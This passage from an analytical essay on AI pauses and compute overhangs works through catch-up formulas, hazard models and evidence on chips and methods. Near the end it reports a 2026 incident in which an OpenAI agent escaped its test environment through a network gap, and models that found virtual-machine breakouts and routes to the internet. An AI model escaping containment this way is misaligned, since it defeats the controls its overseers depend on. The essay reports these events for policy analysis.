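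Withholding models also appeals to governments that worry about China, because Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models. Delaying a release slows those companies too, which leaves the leader with a larger lead that it can use to slow down later. But it also keeps the model from American universities and small companies, which lack the data centers to develop their own.

A fixed delay holds back more progress as AI research speeds up. The June order asks companies to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. At the end of Gan's takeoff period, when research is ten times as fast as at the start, those 30 days would cover as much progress as ten months did at the start. By the time the public first saw a model, its developer could already have replaced it with a much better one. Officials with early access would still see the model in time,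 provided they had the staff to make sense of it.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for research models would avoid this, since it holds back only the developer's own use of a new model. But it would do nothing about misuse, so a model as good at hacking as Mythos might still need a separate delay before release.

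## What happens to speed after a pause: a worked model

Writers on both sides accept that AI progress could speed up after a pause, but few calculate by how much. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a formula. The paper models a single leading company through the takeoff period and calculates when the company would reach each level of capability if it paused but kept receiving chips.

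### How the model sets the speed of progress

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, the Automated Coder, to 1, Top-Expert-Dominating AI. A company moves up the scale at this speed:

speed = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

Research productivity depends on how good the company's best model is, because that model does much of the research. Productivity rises tenfold from the bottom of the scale to the top. The exponent is the research elasticity.

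Compute keeps doubling every six months regardless of the rules, so extra chips alone double the speed of research every twelve months. With better models as well, research is 28 times as fast at the end of an unpaused takeoff period as at the start. Because of this acceleration, the company takes about 15.1 of its 18 months to get halfway up the scale and only 2.9 months to finish.

Most of these inputs are judgments. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's example, and chose the elasticity and the tenfold rise in productivity as illustrations. The doubling time is better supported, because the compute used to train models has grown at about that rate since the early 2010s. In the companion paper on safety research, Gan calls the results "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments".

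The length of the takeoff period is especially uncertain. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project with medians between 9 and 18 months, but each forecaster also gives a 10 percent chance that it takes much longer, with thresholds ranging from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, modeled a different period, from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it. Its median estimate was about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than ten months.

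### The catch-up formula

A company has to do a fixed amount of research to climb from one level to another. A pause changes when and how fast the company does this research, but not how much it has to do.

Count the months from the Automated Coder. Extra chips double research capacity every twelve months, so capacity in month *t* is proportional to 2^(*t*/12). The total between month *a* and month *b* is then proportional to 2^(*b*/12) − 2^(*a*/12). If the company stops in month *z* for *p* months, it forgoes the capacity it would have had in those months, and it has to make this up before it can reach any later level. A level that it would have reached in month *t* now arrives in month *T*, where

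2^(*T*/12) = 2^(*t*/12) + 2^((*z* + *p*)/12) − 2^(*z*/12)

This is Gan's formula written in powers of two. Research productivity cancels out because the company climbs through the same levels with or without the pause.

Suppose a company pauses for 12 months at the start. Without the pause, takeoff would end in month 18, and 2^(18/12) is about 2.83. The pause adds 2 − 1 = 1, which makes 3.83, and 2^(*T*/12) equals 3.83 when *T* is about 23.2. The year-long pause therefore delays the end by only 5.2 months, and active development shrinks from 18 months to about 11.2. If the company had resumed at its old speed, it would have finished in month 30. Gan reports the 5.2-month delay, but the other dates and durations in the examples below are arithmetic from the formula, not results that Gan published.

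When the company restarts, it progresses twice as fast as it would have at that level without a pause. By the end it is only about 35 percent faster, because a company that never paused would also have gained chips by then. Most of the reduction in time comes from the slow early levels. The lower half of the scale takes 9.1 months instead of 15.1, and the upper half takes 2.1 instead of 2.9.

A 12-month pause at the halfway level cuts the time needed to cross the remaining levels from about 2.9 months to 1.5, but it also adds a year of waiting at the halfway level, and takeoff ends in month 28.6. The company recovers only 1.4 months of the year because it has so little left to cross. All 1.4 months are cut from the time spent at the levels where AI is most capable.

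If governments freeze compute as well as research, nothing piles up and the crossing time doesn't change.

Gan's scenario starts when the Automated Coder arrives, but the formula also covers earlier pauses if we assume that compute was already doubling every six months and that research speed responded to it in the same way. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause at various dates. Month 0 is when the Automated Coder would have arrived without a pause.

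| When the 12-month pause begins | Automated Coder arrives | Takeoff ends | Waiting time in takeoff | Crossing time | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | Month 0 | Month 18 | 0 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Four years before month 0 | Month 1.0 | Month 18.4 | 0 months | 17.3 months | 17.3 months |
| Two years before month 0 | Month 3.9 | Month 19.5 | 0 months | 15.6 months | 15.6 months |
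| One year before month 0 | Month 7.0 | Month 20.8 | 0 months | 13.8 months | 13.8 months |
| At the Automated Coder | Month 0 | Month 23.2 | 12 months | 11.2 months | 23.2 months |
| Halfway up the scale | Month 0 | Month 28.6 | 12 months | 16.6 months | 28.6 months |
| At the Automated Coder, with compute frozen | Month 0 | Month 30 | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |

The three early pauses support the overhang objection because each shortens the whole takeoff period. The reduction is largest when the pause ends just before takeoff would have begun. The AI Futures Project similarly expects that starting restraint earlier would add time before the Automated Coder and less time after it. As Calero argued, a pause four years ahead does little harm, since it shortens takeoff by about three weeks. It also does little good, because it delays the Automated Coder by only one month.

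The pause that begins a year ahead adds 7.0 months before takeoff and removes 4.2 months during it, so it is a net loss if a month during takeoff is worth more than about 1.7 earlier months. For the pauses that begin two and four years ahead, the break-even ratio is about 1.6. Many people would value a takeoff month more than that, so an early pause that lets chips accumulate freely looks like a bad trade.

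But the model is biased toward that conclusion, because it assumes that companies keep buying chips at the full rate during the pause and lose no staff, skill or revenue.

The results also depend on the length of takeoff. If takeoff would last 36 months without restraint, a year's pause at the Automated Coder delays its end by only two months, because takeoff then lasts 26 months after the pause. If takeoff would last nine months, the same pause delays its end by about eight months, and takeoff lasts five months after the pause.

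### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan focuses mainly on the chance of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Besides state hazard, which grows with every month a model is in use, the paper counts *step hazard*, which builds up with every gain in capability because nobody yet understands the new, stronger model.

A company that climbs twice as fast spends half as long at each level, so it faces half the state hazard there. Its total step hazard stays the same, because it still takes all the same steps and Gan assumes that speed doesn't change how dangerous each step is.

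Gan adds up the hazard over the takeoff period and converts the total, *H*, into a probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75 percent probability corresponds to a total of about 1.386, half from state hazard and half from step hazard. Three-quarters of the total comes in the upper half of the capability scale, which at full speed is the last three months.

Even if safety researchers never learn anything useful, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, to about 70 percent. In Gan's scenario the Automated Coder is fairly safe, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so a year of waiting adds only 0.028 to the total hazard. After the pause the company has more chips, and this overhang lets it move through the dangerous levels faster, which lowers the total by 0.201.

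A later pause keeps a more dangerous model in place. At month 15 the state hazard is about 0.05 a month, 22 times its starting value. Pausing there for a year adds about 0.62 to the cumulative hazard and the faster crossing removes about 0.25, so the chance of catastrophe rises by 7.7 percentage points. The two effects balance for a pause that starts at month 12.8, and any later pause raises the risk. With a 36-month takeoff period, the early pause lowers the risk by only 2.3 percentage points.

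Rules that slow the company down without stopping it do worse if nobody learns anything. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research raise the risk by 5.4 points when Gan sets them to use a year of delay. A rule that only older models may do AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the time it adds comes near the top of the scale. This weakens the case for saving restraint until late, since extra months with very capable AI help only if people use them to make it safer.

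Learning changes the results much more than speed does. Gan takes the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent and models the regulation as a one-year pause with compute frozen. To match that guess, a month of ordinary safety research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If it does, and the company moves its research compute to safety during a pause near the start, the risk falls from 75 to about 20 percent, even if the company then catches up as fast as it can. Only about 5 points of that 55-point drop would remain if the research taught nobody anything. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers this kind of risk, so the 20 percent is not a forecast.

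The best date for a pause also depends on whether safety research becomes more productive over time and how long its findings stay useful. In the basic scenario, the best time to pause is immediately, because knowledge gained early protects every later model. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, and half of what researchers learned at the beginning is no longer useful by the end, the best start moves to month 9.2. Pausing then lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing at the start, so waiting is only slightly better even on assumptions that favor it.

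### If speed itself is dangerous

The result that an overhang lowers risk depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. When a company climbs twice as fast, the danger per month from new steps doubles but lasts half as long, so the total stays the same. In practice, the danger per month could more than double if a company that trains successors twice as fast skips checks, or if people fail to notice a problem in one model before it has helped build the next.

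Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, similarly distinguish the risk of standing still from the risk of new technology. They argue that once a risky technology exists, further development can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner. But in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they add that faster growth makes the transition riskier if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Gan acknowledges that this is the worry about overhangs.

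A modest change to the assumed link between speed and danger reverses the result. Suppose the monthly danger from new steps rises with the square of speed, so that it quadruples when speed doubles. With Gan's other assumptions, the 12-month pause at the start would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The pause would make no difference if danger rose with roughly the 1.6th power of speed. No one knows the right power, so we can't use the model to determine whether catching up quickly is safe.

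The effect of speed also depends on when the danger ends. Gan's main scenario counts the danger only until Top-Expert-Dominating AI, on the assumption that an AI of that level, if people still control it, can help make its successors safe. Under that assumption, a company that hurries through the last levels reaches safety sooner. If the finished system were still dangerous, hurrying would only expose people to that danger sooner.

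Most importantly, Gan's percentages cover only loss of control to AI. They leave out lock-in by people, such as a company or government using perfectly obedient AI to make its own power permanent. The two dangers may even call for different speeds. Crossing the upper half of the scale in 1.5 months instead of 2.9 gives a dangerous AI model less time to escape control, but it might also leave courts, voters and foreign governments only those 1.5 months to stop someone from taking over.

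### Using the extra chips for something else

In all the catch-up examples, the company goes back to spending half its compute on capability research. It could instead use an eighth of its compute to follow its old path a year late, which Gan calls a replay.

Many options lie between a replay and a race. The table applies the same formula to a 12-month pause at the Automated Coder, varying the share of compute the company spends on capability research afterwards.

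| Share for capability research after the pause | Crossing time | Takeoff ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All compute | 8.6 months | Month 20.6 |
| Half, as before the pause | 11.2 months | Month 23.2 |
| A quarter | 14.4 months | Month 26.4 |
| 15 percent | 17.0 months | Month 29.0 |
| An eighth | 18.0 months | Month 30.0 |

The 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean proposed would therefore prevent nearly all of the catching up after a one-year pause. A longer pause would require a lower cap. After two years, the company's total compute would have grown sixteenfold, so following the old path would take a thirty-second of it.

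The extra compute could make a large difference to safety. In one of Gan's policies, the company does only safety research for a year, then replays its old path with an eighth of its compute and keeps the other seven-eighths on safety. The risk falls to 2 percent, or to 8 percent if safety research is about 30 percent less productive than Gan assumes. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, which few companies could survive.

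A version in which customers lose less starts with 7.5 months of safety research. The company then uses about 21 percent of its compute for capability research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. This leaves a risk of 8 percent. Over five years, customers lose only 4.1 percent of the value they would have received, but over the first two years they lose about half.

The main obstacle is competition. A company that replays reaches every level a year late, while one that catches up starts a year late but ends only about five months late. Gan lets a year of delay stand for the lead over China but leaves the rival out of this model, and a separate model deals with agreements between countries. A rule on compute shares that continued after the pause could keep the company from racing if the rival also followed it or was too far behind to matter.

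### From a fourfold overhang to a hundredfold one

A one-year pause leaves a company with four times the compute it had before, but a long international agreement could leave the world with a hundred times what it had before. The AI Futures Project worries about unused compute mainly under a long agreement, because it expects a purely American slowdown to last about a year at most.

The research elasticity matters much more for a large overhang than for a small one. At an elasticity of 0.5, 100 times the compute makes research 10 times as fast (100^0.5). At about 0.7, the value behind Forethought's criticism of Plan A, it makes research about 25 times as fast.

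Dividing the 18-month takeoff by those numbers exaggerates the speed-up. It gives crossings of 1.8 months and about three weeks, but in Gan's scenario a company that never pauses also gains chips, and ends the 18 months with eight times the compute it started with. A company with a hundredfold overhang crosses too quickly to gain much more. The catch-up formula accounts for this. In the table below, the unpaused takeoff lasts 18 months at both elasticities.

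| Pause at the Automated Coder | Crossing time at 0.5 | Crossing time at 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months, leaving 4 times the compute | 11.2 months | 10.0 months |
| About 40 months, leaving 100 times the compute | 2.9 months | 1.5 months |

After a one-year pause, the choice of elasticity changes the length of the crossing by little more than a month. After a 40-month pause, one elasticity gives a crossing about half as long as the other. The dispute about elasticity therefore matters little for a short pause, but anyone planning a long agreement with growing compute needs to settle it. Even in the slower of the two long cases, governments have less than three months to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken a year and a half.

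### When methods are the larger store

In Gan's model, only chips accumulate during the pause, while the company's research productivity stays where it was when the pause began. In a simple 2023 model of how a pause could backfire, the largest overhang is instead in *software efficiency*, or how much capability developers can get from a given amount of computing.

The 2023 model uses the same three inputs as Open Philanthropy's framework, which multiplies the quality of AI software, computing power per dollar, and spending on the largest training run. Takeoff starts when their product reaches a fixed level. Each input can grow only so far, and whatever growth remains when takeoff starts is an overhang.

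Developers therefore can't use up every overhang before takeoff. If they reach the starting level mostly by spending more, they will have needed fewer software improvements and will have more left to find. A pause on software research has a similar effect, because money and chips then have to supply more of the progress. This software overhang consists largely of undiscovered methods, which count as stored because large numbers of AI researchers could find them quickly.

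Spending also determines how many AIs can work as researchers. The computer that trained an AI can run many copies of it as soon as training ends, and a bigger budget means more copies. In the worked model, a hundredfold increase in investment allows ten times as many copies. The worked model also assumes that researchers get in each other's way somewhat, so a hundred times as many make only ten times as much progress.

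In the main simulation, developers use up the room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff. The highest speed during takeoff then rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. Without the additional AI researchers, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. These speeds are absurd as predictions, since each order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and some of the inputs are arbitrary. The comparison is more useful, and in it most of the increase comes from having more AI researchers to work through the undiscovered methods.

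The simulation is only indirect evidence about pauses, because it changes investment, and the claim that a pause on software would work similarly was argued rather than simulated. The effect also disappears if takeoff is far enough away that spending would have reached its maximum anyway. One commenter objected that the model treats the room for extra spending as fixed, although the world's production of AI chips keeps growing. If developers wait, that room gets larger, which is a reason to use chips early and is close to Altman's original argument.

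The two models also measure different things. The 2023 model gives the highest speed AI reaches, which could last only a few weeks, while Gan's formula gives the length of the whole takeoff period. A brief burst might barely change that length. But if researchers kept finding methods during a pause and the company could apply them all on the day it resumed, takeoff would be shorter than the 11.2 months in Gan's scenario. How much shorter depends on how many methods people can find without large training runs to test them.

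## How much progress is stored while AI is held back

Researchers have sometimes found very valuable methods with little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports that the inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 is more than ten times as fast as that machine. If researchers could make discoveries like this during a pause, a ban on large training runs would do little to stop new methods from accumulating.

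### Methods found on small computers

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, checked how unusual the transformer was. He took 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the paper that introduced each one how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The experiments for nine of the 36 took hardly any operations. These nine are mostly faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers can test them without training a whole model, though some tests briefly need many chips.

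Barnett then found that a strict cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted lets people keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so on this evidence at least half of the innovations would still have been possible under it. That helps explain why the treaty also bans the research behind such innovations.

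The true share could be lower than half because papers usually leave out failed experiments, and because other researchers often do the compute-heavy work of showing that a method still helps in a large model. It could be higher because researchers with few chips would use them more carefully than researchers did for the innovations Barnett counts, and would look for methods that take little compute to test. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, so the half that could still be developed under a cap could account for most of the progress or very little of it.

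The compute used to develop a typical innovation has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and if the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. A cap of eight chips might then block far more than half of innovations. This is hard to tell, because researchers had plenty of chips and may have used more than they needed.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

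A method that takes little compute to discover may still need a lot to be useful. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better methods made the main stage of training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where this gain came from. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed to do equally well.

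Most of the improvements were small, and few halved the compute requirement. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for changes that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, such as better training data, bring the total to about 76, which leaves a gap of nearly 300 times.

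They found most of the missing gain by training both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If this trend continues up to the compute of a large 2023 model, the transformer's advantage grows to about 352 times. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training text multiplies the gain by another 3.7, and it also matters more at large scale. With the remaining improvements, the total gain is 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it.

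The earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), considered this possibility but judged these gains negligible after fitting several statistical models to published results. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they ran experiments. But their largest model had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. When they varied the gap between the two trends by up to 25 percent, the scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. Their study also stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

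If this is right, some predictions of an overhang count the same progress twice. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a company that trains ever-larger models of one modern design. Its methods seem to improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The apparent progress comes from adding chips to a method the company already had. Someone who multiplies the growth of chips during a pause by the usual growth of methods therefore counts part of the chips' effect in both numbers.

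Good methods would also be harder to recognize during a pause, because an idea that is very valuable in a large model may look unimpressive in a small one, or even make it worse. Researchers who could run only small experiments would end the pause with a list of candidates to test at full size before relying on them, which would slow the first months of a rebound. But if one of the candidates were as good as the transformer, a company that had accumulated more chips would gain more from it.

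### Can more thinking replace large experiments?

A company short of compute might hire more researchers, or use AI as researchers, to plan its experiments better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this works. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between compute and research labor, which is how strongly companies change the mix when one becomes cheaper. If the elasticity is above one, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is near zero, extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra compute.

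The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, in 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In a model that counts raw compute, this gives an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58, so labor can replace compute quite easily.

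Their other model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI model. The price of such an experiment rose even faster than salaries because the best AI models kept growing, but companies didn't replace experiments with people, so the estimated elasticity is about zero. The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the AI models.

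The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10 percent for final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, both results could be wrong. The second result is especially vulnerable because assuming a constant ratio fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

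An algorithmic overhang is possible even under the second model. If governments cap the size of training runs but let companies use their chips for research, the best models stop growing while companies keep adding chips. A company whose compute quadruples in a year, as Gan assumes, could then run four times as many experiments at the size of its best model. The cap would make it easier to find new methods unless governments also limited research compute.

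The three studies seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. Barnett estimates the resources needed to demonstrate a method for the first time, Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much compute it takes to benefit from one, and Whitfill and Wu study what companies chose to buy. A method can take few resources to find but many to confirm, and help only in a very large model. All three studies describe years when leading companies could get more compute every year, which researchers in a strict pause could not do.

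### A rough size for the store of methods

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* can be used to estimate how much progress would accumulate. Its calibration assumes that each year, methods have become about three times as efficient and research effort (staff and experimental compute combined) has also tripled. Progress has therefore stayed fast partly because companies kept increasing their research effort.

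If a pause holds research effort at its existing level, and doubling the effort doubles the number of discoveries, methods would be about 2.1 times as efficient after one year instead of 3 times, and about 4.3 times as efficient after three years instead of 27 times. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar amount of progress, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize as 1.5 times a year at small scale, or 3.4 times in three years.

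These numbers are much smaller than the factor of 23 that comes from halving the compute requirement every eight months for three years. If methods improved only three- or fourfold, the combined overhang after a three-year pause would be about 60 to 80 times rather than 400, and chips and spending would account for most of it. The estimate could still be too low, because Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold progress a year across all stages of training, and researchers get more help from AI than they used to.

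### Chips that are already on order

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 how long companies wait for more compute. They can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building a data center for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years. The largest data centers and their power plants take two to three years. A company that needs a new factory for advanced chips waits four or five years.

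Because of these delays, a short pause would do little to stop chips from arriving. If a company stopped ordering on the first day of a one-year pause, it would still receive much of what it had ordered over the previous two years. It could cancel a half-built data center, but it would lose a lot of money and might need the building as soon as the pause ended. In a longer pause, the existing orders would run out after two or three years, and supply would then depend on whether customers still wanted the chips.

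The delays also slow growth when nobody pauses. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, which would postpone a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Epoch also estimated that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, well below the fourfold growth in Gan's scenario. The world's total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to a 2026 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

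The table applies these rates to Gan's model. In each case, a company pauses for a year at the Automated Coder while its compute grows by the amount shown. Compute growth then returns to Gan's rate. Without a pause, the crossing would take 18 months.

| Compute at the end of the pause, relative to the start | Research speed when work resumes | Crossing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no new chips) | 1.0 times | 18.0 months |
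| 1.3 (the same spending on cheaper chips) | 1.15 times | 16.5 months |
| 2.2 (OpenAI's recent growth) | 1.5 times | 13.9 months |
| 3.3 (growth of the world's AI chips) | 1.8 times | 12.1 months |
| 4 (Gan's assumption) | 2.0 times | 11.2 months |

At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, the pause would shorten the crossing by about four months instead of nearly seven, which is still a substantial loss. Epoch AI also thinks governments or companies could reduce the delays if they were determined enough. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a data center with over 100,000 H100s in 122 days, although projects of that size typically take one to two years.

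### From a surplus to a shortage

When Altman and Belrose wrote in 2023, the world had a lot of spare capacity that it could turn over to AI, as Second Thoughts' mid-2026 essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, factories made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making chips for AI. The text that models learn from was already digital, and most office work was done on computers. The supply of AI computing has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

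By 2026 this reserve was running out. AI agents can work for hours on a single request, and demand for them has grown faster than the supply of chips. Companies have tightened usage limits, and the rental price of four-year-old H100s has risen sharply after years of decline. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's memory chip production in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027.

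Developers have largely used up the spare chips early, as Altman wanted. In 2023, a sudden rise in AI investment could still draw on factories that were making other things. In a few years, a company that wants much more compute than its rivals may have to wait for someone to build a new factory. After a pause, developers could use the chips that had piled up, but they would find it hard to buy many more at once.

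But the shortage makes a partial pause more likely to leave an overhang, because customers would quickly rent any chips the pause freed. After the pause, a company could use those chips for research as soon as it was willing to serve fewer customers.

Companies can quickly change how they use their chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. The shortage could also end if customers lost interest in AI agents.

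### Warships after the naval treaties

AI Impacts searched for technologies that caught up after a halt and found few, if any. One possible case is the US Navy between the world wars. In 1922, five naval powers agreed in Washington to build almost no new battleships for ten years, and in 1930 three of them extended the ban to the end of 1936. The United States put no new battleship into service between 1923 and 1941, then added ten in about three years.

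Whether this counts as catching up depends on the measure. HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in 1906, displaced about 18,000 tons, and the largest warship of 1920, HMS *Hood*, displaced about 42,000. At the same rate of growth, the largest warship of 1941 would have displaced about 150,000 tons. Japan's *Yamato*, the largest that year, displaced roughly 64,000. Size didn't return to the old curve, though docks and canals might have prevented much larger ships anyway. American construction did surge, but the Second World War would have caused a surge whether or not the treaties had left anything stored up.

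The inputs that improved had other buyers. Engineers kept developing engines for merchant ships and cruisers, and the American battleships of the 1940s could travel at 27 to 33 knots, compared with 21 for their predecessors. The skills and factories used only for battleships declined. By the late 1930s, Britain couldn't make enough armor plate and ordered some from Czechoslovakia. AI chips are like the engines because customers keep paying for them during a partial pause, while experience with the very largest training runs is more like the armor plate.

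AI could still rebound in a way that warships couldn't. A battleship took three or four years to build, and finishing one didn't help anybody design the next. A company can finish a training run in months, copy the model onto all its chips within days, and put the copies to work on the next model. So the lack of a historical example is only weak evidence that AI wouldn't catch up. It is better evidence against the idea that technologies generally return to their old trend after an interruption, as if progress had continued while nobody was working on them.

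### China under export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese researchers can still improve their methods, so the controls partially test how far better methods can make up for limited access to advanced chips.

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer succeeding under export controls. It developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, though this count may be inflated because developers tend to cite their own work. Barnett infers that export controls probably won't slow the rate at which rival countries find new methods, because those countries already have enough chips for the experiments.

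Second Thoughts argues that people exaggerate how much more efficient Chinese developers have become. American companies have pursued efficiency just as hard, and the cost of a given level of AI capability has fallen about tenfold a year. The essay puts Chinese models roughly eight months behind American ones, partly because they do better on benchmarks than in real use. China also lacks the data centers to run AI agents as heavily as Americans do. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that new methods help most at large scale. Chinese developers can find or copy good methods but get less out of them.

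The controls can't show how much progress a worldwide pause would store up, because Chinese companies learned from American models throughout and smuggled chips fill many of China's data centers. The controls were also still in force in 2026, so there has been no restart to observe. The episode does show that a country with far fewer chips can stay within months of the leader as long as the leader keeps advancing.

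China is also building its own chip industry, and would probably be doing so without the controls. If it succeeds, a restriction on imported chips could end with China having a larger supply than anyone expected, though according to Second Thoughts this will take many years.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that the company would take a two-week break from some of its reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the September pause as the second in three months.

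The September pause began after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. On September 20, the agent, which was supposed to search for information, found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot on the internet. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three. OpenAI then stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, but ChatGPT and its services for other companies continued as usual. These details come from *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The pause lasted until October 1.

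Eleven days is too short to leave a measurable overhang. If compute doubles every six months, a company's compute grows about 4 percent in that time, which at Gan's elasticity speeds up research by about 2 percent. The two weeks in August would have added only slightly more. OpenAI's rivals also kept working, so if OpenAI had quickly returned to its old pace, it would have done so partly in response to them.

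Some progress was lost rather than stored in the September pause. OpenAI said it would not restart the training run in which the agent escaped. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model from straying from its task, so some of the computing used for the old run was wasted. A longer pause caused by an accident might force a company to discard much more.

A company can also put its models to other work during a pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company moved training into an offline environment and used its strongest models to look for ways out. The models found ways to break out of well-protected virtual machines and new routes to the internet. 北京商报 reported that Anthropic had also paused inessential training after escapes by its own models, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security and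 reliability. For a few weeks, at least, safety work took up staff and compute that would otherwise have gone into better models.

### Research that AI speeds up

Most of the evidence on methods comes from years when people did nearly all the research. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate of how much this has changed at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on models, computing and employees, and interviewed about 15 people there.

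METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to help from AI. If that guess is right, Anthropic would have improved its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

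The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It may not apply to work without clear right answers. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

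If the estimate is about right, AI help could add considerably to the store of methods. Dividing 1.9 by 1.2 suggests that researchers with AI get about 1.6 times as much done as they would without it. In the earlier calculation, methods improved 2.1-fold in a year if research effort stayed the same. With 1.6 times the effort, they would improve about 2.8-fold, which is close to the usual threefold. This is only a rough guide, because METR measured how fast the models improve, not how fast researchers find new methods. But it suggests that a pause would store more progress now than in 2023 if staff could keep using today's models for research.

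By the estimates of Cunningham, of METR, and colleagues, AI help would not produce runaway progress during a pause that held staff and compute constant. Methods would keep improving, but at a slowing rate. The estimates measure capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, each additional point on the index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Since companies introduced coding agents, a point has added about 9 percent.

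The 9 percent is a rough figure based on how much AI engineers think the tools help them, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it has been rising. A company that resumed after a pause would also have more chips to run AI researchers on. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. If large experiments are the bottleneck, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, the extra researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results. Otherwise, a company could work through a year's worth of stored methods much faster than its human staff could have in 2023.

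## How a pause ends

Most of the harm from an overhang depends on how the pause ends, because stored chips and methods don't speed up AI until somebody uses them for research. A company that comes out of a two-year pause with sixteen times its old compute might still move at its old speed if the law requires it to and its rivals obey the same law. If the law lapses, the company will probably move several times faster.

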